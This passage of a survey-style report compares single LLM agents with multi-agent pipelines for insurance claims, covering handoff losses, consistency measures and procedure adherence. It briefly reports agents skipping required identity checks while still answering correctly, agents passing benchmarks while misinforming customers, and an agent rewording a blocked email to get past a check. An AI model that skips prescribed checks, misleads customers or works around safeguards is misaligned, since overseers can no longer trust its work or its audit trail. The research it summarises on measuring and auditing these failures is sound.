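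Bu and colleagues found that when only one later call can have the original problem, it should be the call after the handoff that loses information, not an earlier one. They built a pipeline whose first handoff was a full restatement of the problem and whose second was a bare list of quantities. Giving the original problem to the call after the list beat giving it to the call before the list for all seven models on both benchmarks. On MATH-500, giving it to the call before the list was worse than giving it to neither for all seven. With Gemma-3-12B, doing so lowered the score by 2.5 points, while giving it to the call after the list raised the score by 23.5 points, compared with 25.0 when every call had the problem. The call before the list already had a full restatement, and anything more it learned from the original could reach later calls only through the list.

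For the insurer, the cheapest fix is to give the coverage call the driver's messages along with the fields. Most claim conversations are short, so this adds little cost, and the program still controls the order of the steps.

Newer models still lose accuracy when work passes between modules. Gemma-4-12B solved 86.5% of MATH-500 in a single call and 45.0% in the strict pipeline, and repeating the problem brought it back to 82.0%. But all these models are small, and nearly all of the evidence is about mathematics. On the one other task that gave clean results, the loss was smaller in all four comparisons, which covered only two models. These results are therefore not a reason to expect a 40-point loss in an insurance pipeline.

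Repairing the handoffs also didn't make the pipeline worth building. The repaired four-call pipeline beat a single call in 17 of 104 comparisons and scored 12 points lower on average. This is roughly what one would expect, because a short mathematics problem contains little for a model to lose track of, so a fresh context doesn't help.

### The gain from a fresh context

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, October 2026) models the loss and the gain together. It treats a task as a chain of steps that must all succeed. A step is more likely to fail when the LLM's context is longer, and the paper calls the extra failures the attention tax. Dividing the chain among modules resets the context, but each handoff adds its own loss, the handoff tax.

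Chances of success multiply along a chain, which makes them awkward to compare, so the model uses logarithms. A step that succeeds with probability *p* has a loss of −ln *p*. The losses of the steps add up, and a chain with total loss *G* succeeds with probability *e*^(−*G*). A small loss is about equal to the chance of failure, so a step with a loss of 0.02 fails about 2% of the time.

The running example is an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. The task statement takes 1,000 tokens and each transaction adds 400. A step with *c* tokens in the context has a loss of *g(c)* = 0.002 + 0.000005*c*. At the first step, the context holds 1,400 tokens and the loss is 0.009, so the agent fails a little under 1% of the time. By the 22nd step, the context holds 9,800 tokens and the chance of failure is about 5%.

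On a ledger with ten transactions, a single agent's loss rises from 0.009 at the first step to 0.027 at the tenth. The losses add up to 0.18, so the agent succeeds with probability *e*^(−0.18), or 84%. If each transaction instead goes to a fresh module that starts from the task statement and a 300-token summary, the probability falls to 75%. The first module needs no summary and has a loss of 0.009. Each of the other nine has 1,700 tokens in its context and a loss of 0.0105, plus a handoff loss of 0.02, so the total is 0.009 + 9 × 0.0305 = 0.2835. If two modules take five transactions each, they lose 0.065 and 0.0725, and the single handoff adds 0.02, for a total of 0.1575 and a success probability of 85%.

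| Transactions | One agent | New module every step | New module every five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 75% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 56% | 71% |
| 30 | 32% | 41% | 59% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 5% | 16% |

One-step modules overtake the single agent between 21 and 22 transactions. Each handoff gives a net gain from the 12th transaction on, but it takes until the 22nd to make up for the net losses from the earlier ones. In general, one-step modules do better once the number of steps exceeds 2(*h* + *λs*)/(*λk*), where *λ* is the curve's rise per token, *k* the number of new tokens per step, *s* the length of the summary in tokens and *h* the handoff loss. Here the threshold is 2 × 0.0215/0.002 = 21.5.

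The best number of steps per module is √(2*h*/(*λk*)), about 4.5 in this example, which is why the five-step modules do so well. Modules should have more steps if more is lost at each handoff, and fewer if the context grows faster or the model's performance drops more sharply as the context gets longer.

Anchan and Sen chose plausible values for these parameters and did not measure them, so 22 steps is not a threshold for a real system. The more useful result is that if length doesn't hurt the model at all, the curve is flat, handoffs have drawbacks but no benefit, and the single agent is at least as good at every length. Tran and Kiela reach the same conclusion from the same assumption.

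### A test of the model on real ledgers

Anchan and Sen also ran the ledger task with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort. They generated 100 ledgers of each length (20, 50 and 100 transactions). Some transactions referred to earlier ones only by number. For example, a reversal cancelled a deposit or withdrawal from three to twelve steps before, so the model needed either the earlier text or a good note on it. One design kept a single conversation going, while the other started a new one every five transactions from a note with the current balance, every open hold and the last twelve transactions.

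They first measured the two taxes separately. In the single conversation, the share of failed steps rose from 2.7% with under 2,000 tokens of context to 71% with over 36,000. The measured handoff loss was about 0.036. Putting these into the model, they calculated that the five-step modules should overtake the single agent at around 10 transactions. They then compared the predictions with the full runs:

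| Transactions | Correct final balance, one agent | Correct final balance, five-step modules |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

The modules did better at all three lengths, as the model predicted. On a related score that ignores fee calculations, the predicted success rates were within nine points of the observed rates.

This is the most direct evidence for the gain from short contexts, but no ledger was shorter than 20 transactions, so the runs don't show the crossover itself. The estimate of 10 has a range of 6 to 27, and the handoff loss is so uncertain that it could be zero. Anchan and Sen settled the details of their analysis after the runs had finished, so "prediction" slightly overstates what they did. The 10% result on the longest ledgers is also poor for accounting. A real company would let the model read the transactions and leave the sums to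 code.

The handoffs also worked well because the instructions for the note specified exactly what the next module would need, a reason that Bu and colleagues would recognise. A module given only a running total could not have reversed a deposit. Anchan and Sen cite an extreme case in which Meyerson and colleagues had models solve a million-step Towers of Hanoi puzzle without an error. Each call received the complete position of the disks and made a single move, so the handoff lost essentially nothing. An insurer can come close to this if the claim file is complete, but facts that nobody planned for, such as the parcel deliveries, make it incomplete.

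The modular system cost less to run than the single agent, although people usually expect more modules to cost more. On 100 transactions, the single agent read 2.0 million tokens per ledger because every call resent the whole conversation, while the modules read 0.2 million. The usual discount for repeated text would remove most of that cost difference, since the single agent's conversation only grows at the end. Both designs wrote about 10,000 tokens per ledger on 100 transactions. On 20, the modules wrote twice as many tokens as the single agent, and almost all of the extra was notes.

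The steepness of the curve also depends on what counts as a failure. In an earlier pilot, Anchan and Sen gave the same model short arithmetic problems after up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text. The model got the number wrong 5.5% of the time with no extra text and 6.0% with the most. But the instructions at the top also asked for a final line in a fixed format, and the share of replies without that line rose from zero to 25.5%, or 51 replies. The number was right in 47 of these, yet a program that reads the answer line would have rejected all 51. Anchan and Sen expect that repeating the format instruction next to the question would fix much of this, though they haven't tested it. Repeating the instruction would be easy to try in any long prompt before splitting it up.

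### Automated designs against a simple vote

A system can also use extra model calls to ask one model the same question several times and take the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. This involves no handoff between modules, and it helps as long as the answers don't all go wrong together. Anchan and Sen give an illustration with a step that fails 5.5% of the time. If all the answers copy one another 12% of the time, voting can't reduce the failure rate below about 0.7%, however many answers there are.

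In June 2026, Jwalapuram and colleagues compared six frameworks that design multi-agent systems automatically with a baseline that takes a vote among five answers. Some of the frameworks let a model write and revise the code that connects the agents, and one uses a model trained to delegate. The tests covered graduate-level science questions, hard mathematics, software bugs and BrowseComp-Plus, a set of research questions with a fixed collection of documents.

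They worried that such benchmarks might not suit multi-agent systems, so they also wrote a task that should suit them. Each problem contains 30 days of share prices for several companies and a list of trades by two to six investors. The model has to work out which investor could have reached a given profit first, or last. The calculations for each investor are independent, so separate modules can do them in parallel, and most of the prices are irrelevant to any one investor.

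For this task the team built a pipeline by hand. One model call extracts the names of the investors, the profit target and the rule for choosing a winner. A Python program then starts a separate chain of calls for each investor. One call finds the relevant trades and prices, and another does the calculation using only those. The program then compares the results and picks the winner. The table gives GPT-5's accuracy and the total cost of each system on two of the tasks.

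| System | BrowseComp-Plus | Investor task |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 83.3% ($13) | 48.5% ($147) |
| Five answers and a vote | 83.9% ($67) | 57.0% ($478) |
| DyLAN | 76.2% ($46) | 61.3% ($1,190) |
| MAS-Zero | 71.6% ($1,370) | 33.8% ($9,239) |
| AFlow | 75.8% ($190) | 56.9% ($901) |
| MaAS | 81.6% ($126) | 54.5% ($795) |
| ADAS | 67.6% ($650) | 20.2% ($427) |
| MAS-Orchestra | 77.9% ($87) | 63.0% ($910) |
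| Pipeline built by hand | not built | 96.5% ($555) |

On BrowseComp-Plus, every automated design did worse and cost more than a single answer from GPT-5. The vote scored only half a point higher than the single answer, at five times the price. On the investor task, two of the six designs beat the vote by 4 to 6 points but cost 2 to 2.5 times as much.

Jwalapuram and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that automated designs consistently underperform the vote. On the mathematics questions, GPT-5 scored 38.2% with MAS-Zero and 37.6% with MAS-Orchestra, against 33.9% with the vote, and MAS-Orchestra cost only about a quarter more than the vote. The dollar figures also include the cost of searching for a design. A company would pay that once for a framework like AFlow or ADAS, so the table overstates what those would cost to run every day. MAS-Zero, however, searches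 for a new design for every question.

On inspection, many of the generated systems amounted to voting. DyLAN assigns its agents different roles, but with GPT-5 they agreed immediately in over 90% of cases. Replacing the specialists with four identical assistants changed GPT-4o's accuracy on the science questions from 53.4% to 54.4%. Half of AFlow's 14 final designs just ran one prompt three times and combined the answers. Such systems add coordination overhead without giving any module a shorter context or a different job.

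The hand-built pipeline did both, and it raised GPT-5 from 57.0% to 96.5% at 16% higher cost. It raised GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, from 26.1% to 36.1% at about a third of the cost of the vote. GPT-4o, the oldest of the three, barely changed, going from 22.1% to 22.6%. It still made mistakes finding prices and doing sums when it had only the relevant text. In Anchan and Sen's terms, a fresh context removes only the failures that length causes, and GPT-4o's failures had other causes.

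Short contexts may not explain the whole gain. The same team wrote the task and the pipeline, and chose a task that splits neatly. The program also picked the winner, so the model had one less thing to get wrong. It's also unclear how long the contexts were, because Jwalapuram and colleagues describe a collection of over 50,000 tokens in one place and an average prompt of about 4,300 in another. If the second figure is right, GPT-5 probably struggled less with length than with keeping several similar calculations apart. Separate modules would help with that too, but for a reason that also applies to short prompts.

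### Which tasks divide well

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the widest comparison and covers more kinds of task. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, using either a single agent or one of four multi-agent designs. In these designs, the agents worked independently, followed a central agent, all exchanged messages with one another, or combined central direction with message exchange. Every design had the same total limit on rounds of work. The study covered 260 combinations of model, task and design.

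On questions for a junior financial analyst, a single agent scored 34.9% and a team directed by a central agent scored 63.1%. In the team, one agent could read company filings while another searched the news, and neither needed the other's results. On PlanCraft, where the model crafts objects in Minecraft, a single agent scored 56.8%, the centrally directed team 28.2% and agents working independently 17.0%. Each move there depends on the last. In one example, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object. The team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although looking up either the recipe or the inventory took no effort. Averaged over all the benchmarks and team arrangements, using several agents made almost no difference (−0.3%).

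Su and Wu (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, reached a similar theoretical result for training. They found that specialised agents need fewer examples than one general agent when the subtasks are independent, but that this advantage shrinks when the subtasks depend on each other.

Kim and colleagues also offer a rule of thumb that once a single agent gets about 45% of a task right, adding more agents stops helping. This rests on weaker evidence than their comparisons. They get the threshold by dividing one coefficient of a statistical model by another, and the first, the effect of the number of agents, is not distinguishable from zero. The full model explains 37% of the variation in performance on configurations it hadn't seen, and a simpler one that uses only the model's general ability and the number of tools and agents explains 36%. An earlier version of *Towards a Science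 of Scaling Agent Systems*, with four benchmarks, reported 51%. There are also exceptions to the rule. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the single agent scored 34.4%, well under the threshold, and adding agents under central direction lowered this to 27.8%.

They also report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, against 4.4 times for a centrally directed team. These figures estimate, from the tokens in the traces, the extra work that coordination failures cause. The share of tasks that failed rose far less, by a factor of 1.1 to 1.3 in the multi-agent designs.

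Independent agents used 58% more tokens than a single agent, agents exchanging messages 263% more, a centrally directed team 285% more, and the mixed arrangement 515% more. For a task like the financial one, raising the score from 35% to 63% may justify using nearly four times as many tokens. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, every multi-agent arrangement scored below the single agent's 52.2%, so the extra tokens brought no improvement. However, Kim and colleagues ran only 20 of those bugs for each combination, so the smaller gaps could easily be noise.

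The deer claim is closer to PlanCraft than to the financial questions, because the coverage decision needs the policy check and the payment needs both. In a six-car pile-up, by contrast, each car has its own policy, repair estimate and witness statements, so separate modules could process each file without the others. Only the decision about who was at fault needs all six files, and the module that makes it should have the original witness statements as well as the summaries.

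## Does the system do the same thing each time?

However an insurer divides the work, it will want the next deer claim handled like the last one. That can mean the same payment, the same steps in the same order, or steps that match the company's written procedure. A system can achieve the first two without the third. For example, an agent that always takes the driver's word for what his policy covers, and pays, reaches the same result by the same steps every time but never checks the policy.

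### Where the variation comes from

An LLM writes one token at a time. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

*P(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)*

where *zᵢ* is the score of token *i* and *T* is the temperature, a setting that developers can adjust on many models. The software then picks a token at random according to these probabilities. Suppose that in a borderline case the coverage call gives "covered" a probability of 60% and "unclear" 40% at a temperature of 1. Two drivers with identical claims would then get different answers almost half the time. At a temperature of 0.5 the split is 69 to 31, and at 0.1 it is 98 to 2. At zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score.

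Models that run on a supplier's servers can still vary at a temperature of zero, because the scores themselves shift. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives two causes. The server processes many customers' requests in one batch, and the other requests slightly change the arithmetic for each one. Successive requests may also go to different chips. The paper plots the probabilities that GPT-4.1 returned over two weeks for the one-letter prompt "x", and they fluctuate. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured such shifts across several chips, models and batch sizes. They were negligible for tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. This noise therefore matters most when the model is undecided, as it is in the borderline claim.

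In an agent, a small difference can grow. If the model words its first question differently, the driver answers differently, and both messages are in the context for every later call. A prompt-based agent also has to work out from the text, on every run, which step comes next, which tool it needs and what the result means. Schabert and Peters found that when the whole procedure was in its prompt, a small model, Ministral 3 8B, used an average of 20 different sequences of tool calls per procedure, and 44 on one of them. A program that runs the steps removes this last source of variation, but every model call inside it still has the other two.

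To measure how much variation remains in practice, Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task, at a temperature of zero where that setting was available. The tasks were airline customer service requests and general research questions. Even the newest models often succeeded on one run and failed on another. They tended to take the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways to solve a problem. Many models also gave different results when the team rephrased the request without changing its meaning, which is a problem for an insurer because drivers will describe a collision with a deer in different words.

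Some of this variation doesn't matter. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, propose listing in advance the properties of a result that later steps depend on, and treating two results as equivalent if they agree on all of them. For the deer claim, the list might be the amount, the policy clause and whether an adjuster has to review the file. The order of the questions and the wording of the letter could then vary freely, as long as a fixed check examines the listed properties before any money is paid out.

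The weakness is that the list of requirements may be incomplete. In the paper's example, a coding agent adds a check on bank account numbers to a payment system. If the requirements don't mention lowercase letters, one run may accept them and another reject them, and both runs would pass. An insurer that forgot to list paid delivery work would have the same problem.

Mandl and colleagues also summarise an experiment in which Dhage ran agents repeatedly on regulated tasks. Restricting the agent to a fixed set of states, forcing its choice of tool and validating its output had mixed effects on repeatability. When the software also checked the agent's plan against a fixed format before any tool ran, most configurations became fully repeatable.

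### Eight successes in a row

A system that handles a claim correctly 90% of the time has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of handling it correctly eight times in a row, if the runs are independent. At 99% per run, the chance is 92%.

*τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, introduced a consistency measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all *k* attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, so it rises with more attempts while pass^k falls. To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task *n* times, count the successes *c*, and compute the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes. If an agent succeeds in nine of ten runs, 36 of the 45 possible pairs contain only successes, so its estimated chance of succeeding twice in a row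 is 80%.

Raising the average success rate to the power *k* gives the correct pass^k only if every run of every task has the same chance of success. If a system handles ten kinds of claim and gets each kind right 90% of the time, pass^8 is 43%. If it always gets nine kinds right and always gets the tenth wrong, the average is still 90%, but pass^8 is also 90%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows more generally that when runs share a hidden condition that affects their success, pass^k is at least as high as the simple power, and a large gap between the two is a sign that the runs are not independent.

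The gap is large in practice. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites the original τ-bench result for GPT-4o, which completed 61% of the retail tasks on average but only 25% on all eight attempts. CAR-bench, a more recent agent benchmark, uses three attempts per task. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) used twenty, on 507 tasks from five kinds of business, including 100 from car insurance. The agents had to question a simulated customer, follow a written policy and leave the company's records in the right state. The last column of the table is the average success rate raised to the power *k*.

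| Model and test | Average success | Success on every run | If all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, τ-bench shop | 61% | 25% (8 runs) | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, CAR-bench | 67% | 58% (3 runs) | 30% |
| GPT-5, CAR-bench | 65% | 54% (3 runs) | 27% |
| Claude Opus 5, business tasks | 66.5% | 47.5% (20 runs) | under 0.1% |
| Kimi K3, business tasks | 57.4% | 17.6% (20 runs) | under 0.1% |
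| Qwen3.8-27B, business tasks | 51.7% | 10.9% (20 runs) | under 0.1% |

Claude Opus 5 got nearly half of the business tasks right in all twenty attempts. The other 19 points of its average came from tasks it got right only some of the time. Kimi K3's average is only nine points lower, but most of its successes came from tasks it got right inconsistently. An insurer would probably find Claude Opus 5 much easier to work with than the averages suggest, because the insurer could test each kind of claim repeatedly and automate only those the model handles reliably.

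Insurance was the hardest of the five areas, where 14 models averaged 33%. Claude Opus 5 scored 65.8% and GPT-6 Astra 46.6%. The simulated customers were unusually easy to deal with, since they never misremembered anything or changed their minds. For 477 of the 507 tasks, Li and colleagues checked only the company's records, so an agent could pass even if it told the customer something false.

Some failures repeat as reliably as successes. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a set of multi-stage analytical tasks, 11 of 13 agents never got all three attempts right on any task that required them to divert the case. Agents failed the same tasks again when they retried them. Retrying or taking a vote among several answers would do little to fix such errors, but a company can find them in advance by testing.

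It is less clear whether newer models are getting more consistent. In *BC-Bench* (2026), which tests bug fixing in business software, Claude Opus 4.6 beat Claude Opus 4.5 by 5.3 points on average and by 11.9 points on pass^5. But Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in reliability over 24 months. The measures differ, since pass^k rises when a model gets more tasks right, while Rabanser and colleagues chose measures meant to be independent of accuracy.

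Single model calls also vary, so dividing the work into modules doesn't remove the problem. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 136 groups of four closely related questions, all easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam. The best five models got 96% to 98% of single answers right. Each question was attempted four times, and the chance that all 16 answers in a group were right averaged 85.8%. The questions were ones that at least one model had failed before, so models should do better on ordinary questions. But 73% of the wrong answers involved reading pictures, and an insurer's intake module may well have to read photographs of a bumper.

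### The same procedure, whole or one step at a time

All these tests used a prompt-based agent or a single call, so they can't show whether another design would be more consistent. In July and August 2026, Schabert and Peters compared two designs on SOP-Bench, a collection of written business procedures with tasks, simulated tools and known correct answers. It covers work such as classifying dangerous goods, admitting patients and checking the identity of business customers. In one design, the whole procedure was in the system prompt and the model ran it unaided. In the other, a server released the procedure one step at a time, so the model couldn't look ahead.

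The study ran 15,475 trials of 13 procedures on four open-weight models, which anyone can download: Ministral 3 8B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM 5 and Kimi K2.5. All four are weaker than the best models of late 2026. The main results cover 12 procedures, because the thirteenth branches too widely for the adherence measure.

Process adherence is the share of runs in which the system carried out the prescribed steps, whether or not its answer was correct. Schabert and Peters counted a run as adherent if it called at least half of the tools the task required. A correct answer from a run that did not adhere is called ungrounded. Raw accuracy includes ungrounded answers, and grounded accuracy excludes them. The table gives the figure for the whole prompt first, then the figure for one step at a time.

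| Whole prompt / one step at a time | Ministral 3 8B | DeepSeek V3.2 | GLM 5 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process adherence | 76% / 95% | 86% / 97% | 92% / 99% | 95% / 99% |
| Ungrounded answers, share of all trials | 4.5% / 0.3% | 3.1% / 0.2% | 2.1% / 0.2% | 2.3% / 0.2% |
| Path consistency | 53% / 58% | 65% / 78% | 70% / 77% | 74% / 79% |
| Grounded accuracy | 61.0% / 67.5% | 78.6% / 79.0% | 84.8% / 82.0% | 85.5% / 83.8% |
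| Change in raw accuracy, in points | +2.3 | −2.5 | −4.7 | −3.8 |

Adherence rose for every model when the prompt was given one step at a time, and ungrounded answers nearly disappeared. These answers had been a small share overall, but were concentrated in the identity checks on business customers. In that procedure, 31% to 49% of each model's correct answers came from runs that skipped the checks. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, got 73 of 90 cases right with the whole prompt, but in 36 of those it had called fewer than half of the required tools. One step at a time, it got 35 right, all with the checks. It completed no more properly checked cases than before, and it no longer got cases right by guessing. A bank that measured only accuracy would therefore have preferred the whole prompt, though a regulator would not have, because of the skipped checks.

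The step-by-step version lowered the raw accuracy of the three more capable models by 2.5 to 4.7 points, because the shortcuts disappeared and nothing replaced them. Their grounded accuracy barely changed. GLM 5's fell by 2.9 points, but it rises by 0.8 if every procedure counts equally, however many tasks it has. Ministral's grounded accuracy rose by 6.5 points. About two-thirds of that gain came from answers it had previously got right by a shortcut and now got right by following the steps, and its gain in raw accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance. The step-by-step version also cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much per task, before suppliers' discounts for repeated text.

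The effect varied a lot between procedures. Averaged over the four models, grounded accuracy rose by 39.8 points on detecting faked web traffic and by 13.3 on admitting patients, where the models had often ignored the procedure when it was in the prompt. It fell by 21.6 points on classifying videos and by 14.0 on one of two procedures for detecting referral fraud. The two procedures where accuracy fell both branch, and Schabert and Peters think the models needed to look ahead to choose the right branch.

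The largest improvement in their work came from rewriting the procedure. In a preliminary study with DeepSeek V3.2, the original wording gave 60.8% raw accuracy. A stricter version that named the exact tool for each step, spelled out the thresholds and covered the edge cases gave 82.6%. Accuracy was 78.0% when the model received the stricter version one step at a time. After the rewrite, the share of correct answers that were ungrounded also rose from 0.3% to 5.1%, probably because the model could now often infer the answer from the rules without using the tools.

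### How far the step-by-step result holds

Schabert and Peters ran each task only once per model and condition. Their path consistency measure therefore compares different cases that go through the same procedure, and doesn't show what happens when the same case comes in twice. This makes little difference when the procedure is a simple list, and on dangerous goods GLM 5 went from six different tool sequences to one. In a branching procedure, different cases should take different paths, so it isn't necessarily a fault that only 21% to 37% of runs on customer service and email sorting followed the most common path. The average gains in path consistency are clearly above zero only for DeepSeek and GLM. Ministral followed the procedure more often but in more varied ways than before, with 85 different sequences on classifying videos, up from 44.

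The adherence measure is lenient because it checks only the names of the tools called. A run can count as adherent even if it called them in the wrong order, gave them the wrong inputs or ignored their outputs. Schabert and Peters say the shortcut answers on the identity checks used none of the prescribed tools, but their measure shows only that those runs used fewer than half. When they required every expected tool, the result reversed for two models. With the step-by-step server, GLM's adherence fell from 87% to 84% and Kimi's from 89% to 83%.

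They argue that this stricter test isn't reliable either, since SOP-Bench doesn't list which tools each case needs. If researchers infer the list from correct runs with the whole prompt, the step-by-step version looks worse, and if they infer it from correct step-by-step runs, the whole prompt looks worse by a similar amount. The server seems to have made the small model follow the procedure more closely. For the capable models, it stopped the runs that ignored most of the procedure, but it may not have made the rest more complete.

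The comparison was also somewhat uneven. Before the main runs, Schabert and Peters corrected several procedures using the records from the step-by-step version, but did not do the same with the logs from the whole-prompt version. They used the corrected text in both conditions, but the defects they fixed were the ones that step-by-step delivery made visible. They also found these defects on the same tasks they later used for the results.

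The step-by-step version also changed several other things. The model saw shorter instructions, could not look ahead, and got extra guidance at each step, such as to treat an empty tool result as a success. Testing a version that hands out the steps separately but lets the model ask for any of them would show how much the enforcement adds, but nobody has done this. The server also moves on when the model reports that it has finished a step, so the enforcement is not strict. In these tests the models nearly always called tools before reporting, but an insurer that needs certainty would still want the payment tool to look for a recorded policy check.

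### A multi-agent system with no variance

*Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response* (Drammeh, 2025) reports a much stronger result for dividing the work. Drammeh gave an LLM the data from a computer outage and asked what to do. The single agent had to diagnose the cause, recommend actions and assess the risks in one call. The multi-agent system did these jobs in three calls, each passing its output to the next. In 116 runs each, the single agent's answers were good enough to act on 1.7% of the time and the multi-agent system's 100% of the time. The multi-agent system also got exactly the same quality score in every run. Drammeh concludes that the multi-agent system is ready for production use and that a company could guarantee its quality by contract.

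There are good reasons to doubt this. The model was TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters and was very small even for 2025. All the runs used one scenario, in which a login service breaks after an update to version 2.4.0 and the fix is to return to version 2.3.0. The experiment also used a fixed random seed, the number that starts the random choice of tokens. If that seed reached the model, repeating a prompt should give the same text with either design. If it did not, three calls at a temperature of 0.7 leave more room for variation than one, and the code that joins their outputs can't remove that variation.

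The quality score is a weighted sum:

*quality = 0.4 × validity + 0.3 × specificity + 0.3 × correctness*

Validity is the share of actions that are technically possible. It was 1 in every run of both systems, so every run got 0.4 points for it. Specificity is based on a search for text patterns, which gives an action full marks if it contains a version number or the name of a command-line tool such as kubectl. Correctness counts how many words of the action also appear in one reference sentence about rolling the login service back to version 2.3.0 and checking the database connections. Specificity and correctness take only a few values, so different texts can get the same score.

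The prompts differ in the features that the score rewards. In the multi-agent system, the planning prompt instructs the model to be concrete and to give specific commands, version numbers and configuration parameters. The single agent's prompt requests specific commands, but not version numbers or configuration parameters. The printed version also mentions only version 2.4.0, so the single agent would have had to guess the version number in the reference sentence. That number is missing from the printed planning prompt too, yet it appears in the sample answer, so either the paper leaves out part of that prompt or the model guessed. Giving the single agent the planner's wording and the missing version number would have been an easy control. Without it, readers can't tell how much of the gap comes from having three calls.

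The single agent was also consistent. It scored 0.403 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.023, and almost all of that average came from the 0.4 points for validity. Its answer was too vague to act on in 113 of 115 runs (Drammeh excluded one further run that hung for over an hour). On Rabanser and colleagues' measure of outcome consistency, it would score 0.93 out of 1. So the experiment mostly compares a system that was nearly always vague with one that was always specific, and the difference in variance, which the title emphasises, is small.

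It is still plausible that a very small model does better with one job at a time, and Ministral's results with the step-by-step server are consistent with this. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues, 2026), from a company that makes heating and cooling equipment, gives some evidence that a stronger model does too. It compared four GPT-5 calls, each with one analytical job, with a single call that did all four, and a GPT-5 judge preferred the four calls in 80 of 100 runs. The judge compared the quality of the answers, not how much they varied, and GPT-5 had also written the answers.

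In Freeman and colleagues' tests, dividing the work did not always help. When one call extracted the facts and a second wrote the text, the judge preferred the result to a single call's in only 34 of 100 runs. When the researchers put structured data about the equipment into the prompt without dividing the work, the judge preferred the result in all 100. They used different tasks for some of the methods, so these figures can't be used to rank them. But the figures make it more likely that much of the gap Drammeh reported came from what the prompts contained.

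### Why a single prompt can win one comparison and lose the other

Schabert and Peters's results seem to contradict those of Dennis and colleagues, whose single prompt was more consistent than an orchestrator in all three of their procedures. Most of the conflict comes from how the two studies measured consistency. Dennis and colleagues measured it within a single conversation, while Schabert and Peters counted which tools the agent called. A single-prompt agent can hold a coherent conversation with the driver without ever opening his policy, and would then do well on the first measure and badly on the second. Dennis and colleagues could not have detected this because their agents had no tools.

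The designs compared with the single prompt also differed. The orchestrator in the experiment by Dennis and colleagues could make mistakes in its routing calls. The server that Schabert and Peters used makes no routing calls and hands out the steps in a fixed order, so it can't misread a driver and send him back to questions he has already answered.

The two studies broadly agree on accuracy. Schabert and Peters found that capable models lose some raw accuracy when they can't see the whole procedure, and lose the most on procedures with many branches. Dennis and colleagues found something similar with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a capable model, on branching conversations. The step-by-step server's advantage is that it shows the prescribed work took place, and this advantage is greatest when the procedure is a fixed list or the model is weak.

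An insurer's procedure has parts of both kinds. Collecting the policy number and looking up the policy happen in the same order for every driver, and skipping them is unacceptable even when the payment turns out right. Judging coverage depends on whatever the driver has said, including the remark about parcels, so a capable model is likely to do worse at it if it sees only the current step. Schabert and Peters suggest extending their server so that it picks the next step based on the tools' results. That would help where a branch depends on a recorded fact, such as whether the policy had lapsed, but the remark about parcels would reach the server only if a tool or the model had recorded it.

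## What can be explained about a decision

Suppose the remark about parcels does reach the insurer's software, and the software refuses the deer claim because the policy excludes paid delivery work. The driver objects that he had finished his round and was on his way home. To respond, the insurer has to answer the three questions about explainability: which steps ran, which rule applied, and why the model judged as it did.

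| | Prompt-based agent | Pipeline run by code |
|---|---|---|
| Which steps ran | In the trace, if the application logs it | In the trace, and the code limits which steps could have run |
| Which rule led to the refusal | Only the clause the model cited | Exact where code decides, otherwise the label and clause a model returned |
| Why the model judged as it did | Not in the trace | Not in the trace |

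### Which steps ran

Either design can log every step, but the log's usefulness depends on which fields it records. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) describes an agent that reads customer records and emails someone information it should not have sent. The log shows the database query and the email, but not that a check blocked the first draft, that the agent reworded it, or that a person then approved the new version. An auditor therefore can't tell an ordinary run from one that got around the check.

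Nian and colleagues also prove that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant records contain, nobody can determine from the log whether the system complied, however many events the log holds. If the insurer requires an adjuster to approve every refusal above $3,000 but doesn't log approvals, it can't show afterwards that it followed the rule.

Better logging adds little delay. Nian and colleagues cite Aegis, a layer that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed record linked to the previous one, so that later edits can be detected. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per tool call, while a model call takes 1 to 30 seconds. Such a layer works with either design, but only two of the existing approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed offer any protection against undetected changes to the records.

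### From a log to an explanation

Before agents, explaining a model usually meant explaining one prediction. Methods such as SHAP and LIME score each input feature by how much it raised or lowered the output. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho et al., 2026) tests them on classifiers that sort job adverts into IT and non-IT. After slight changes to the data, the ranking of influential words stayed fairly stable for a simple statistical model (a rank correlation of 0.86) and less so for a small neural network (0.61). Such a ranking suits a decision made in one step, but an agent's mistake may lie several calls before the one that produced the answer.

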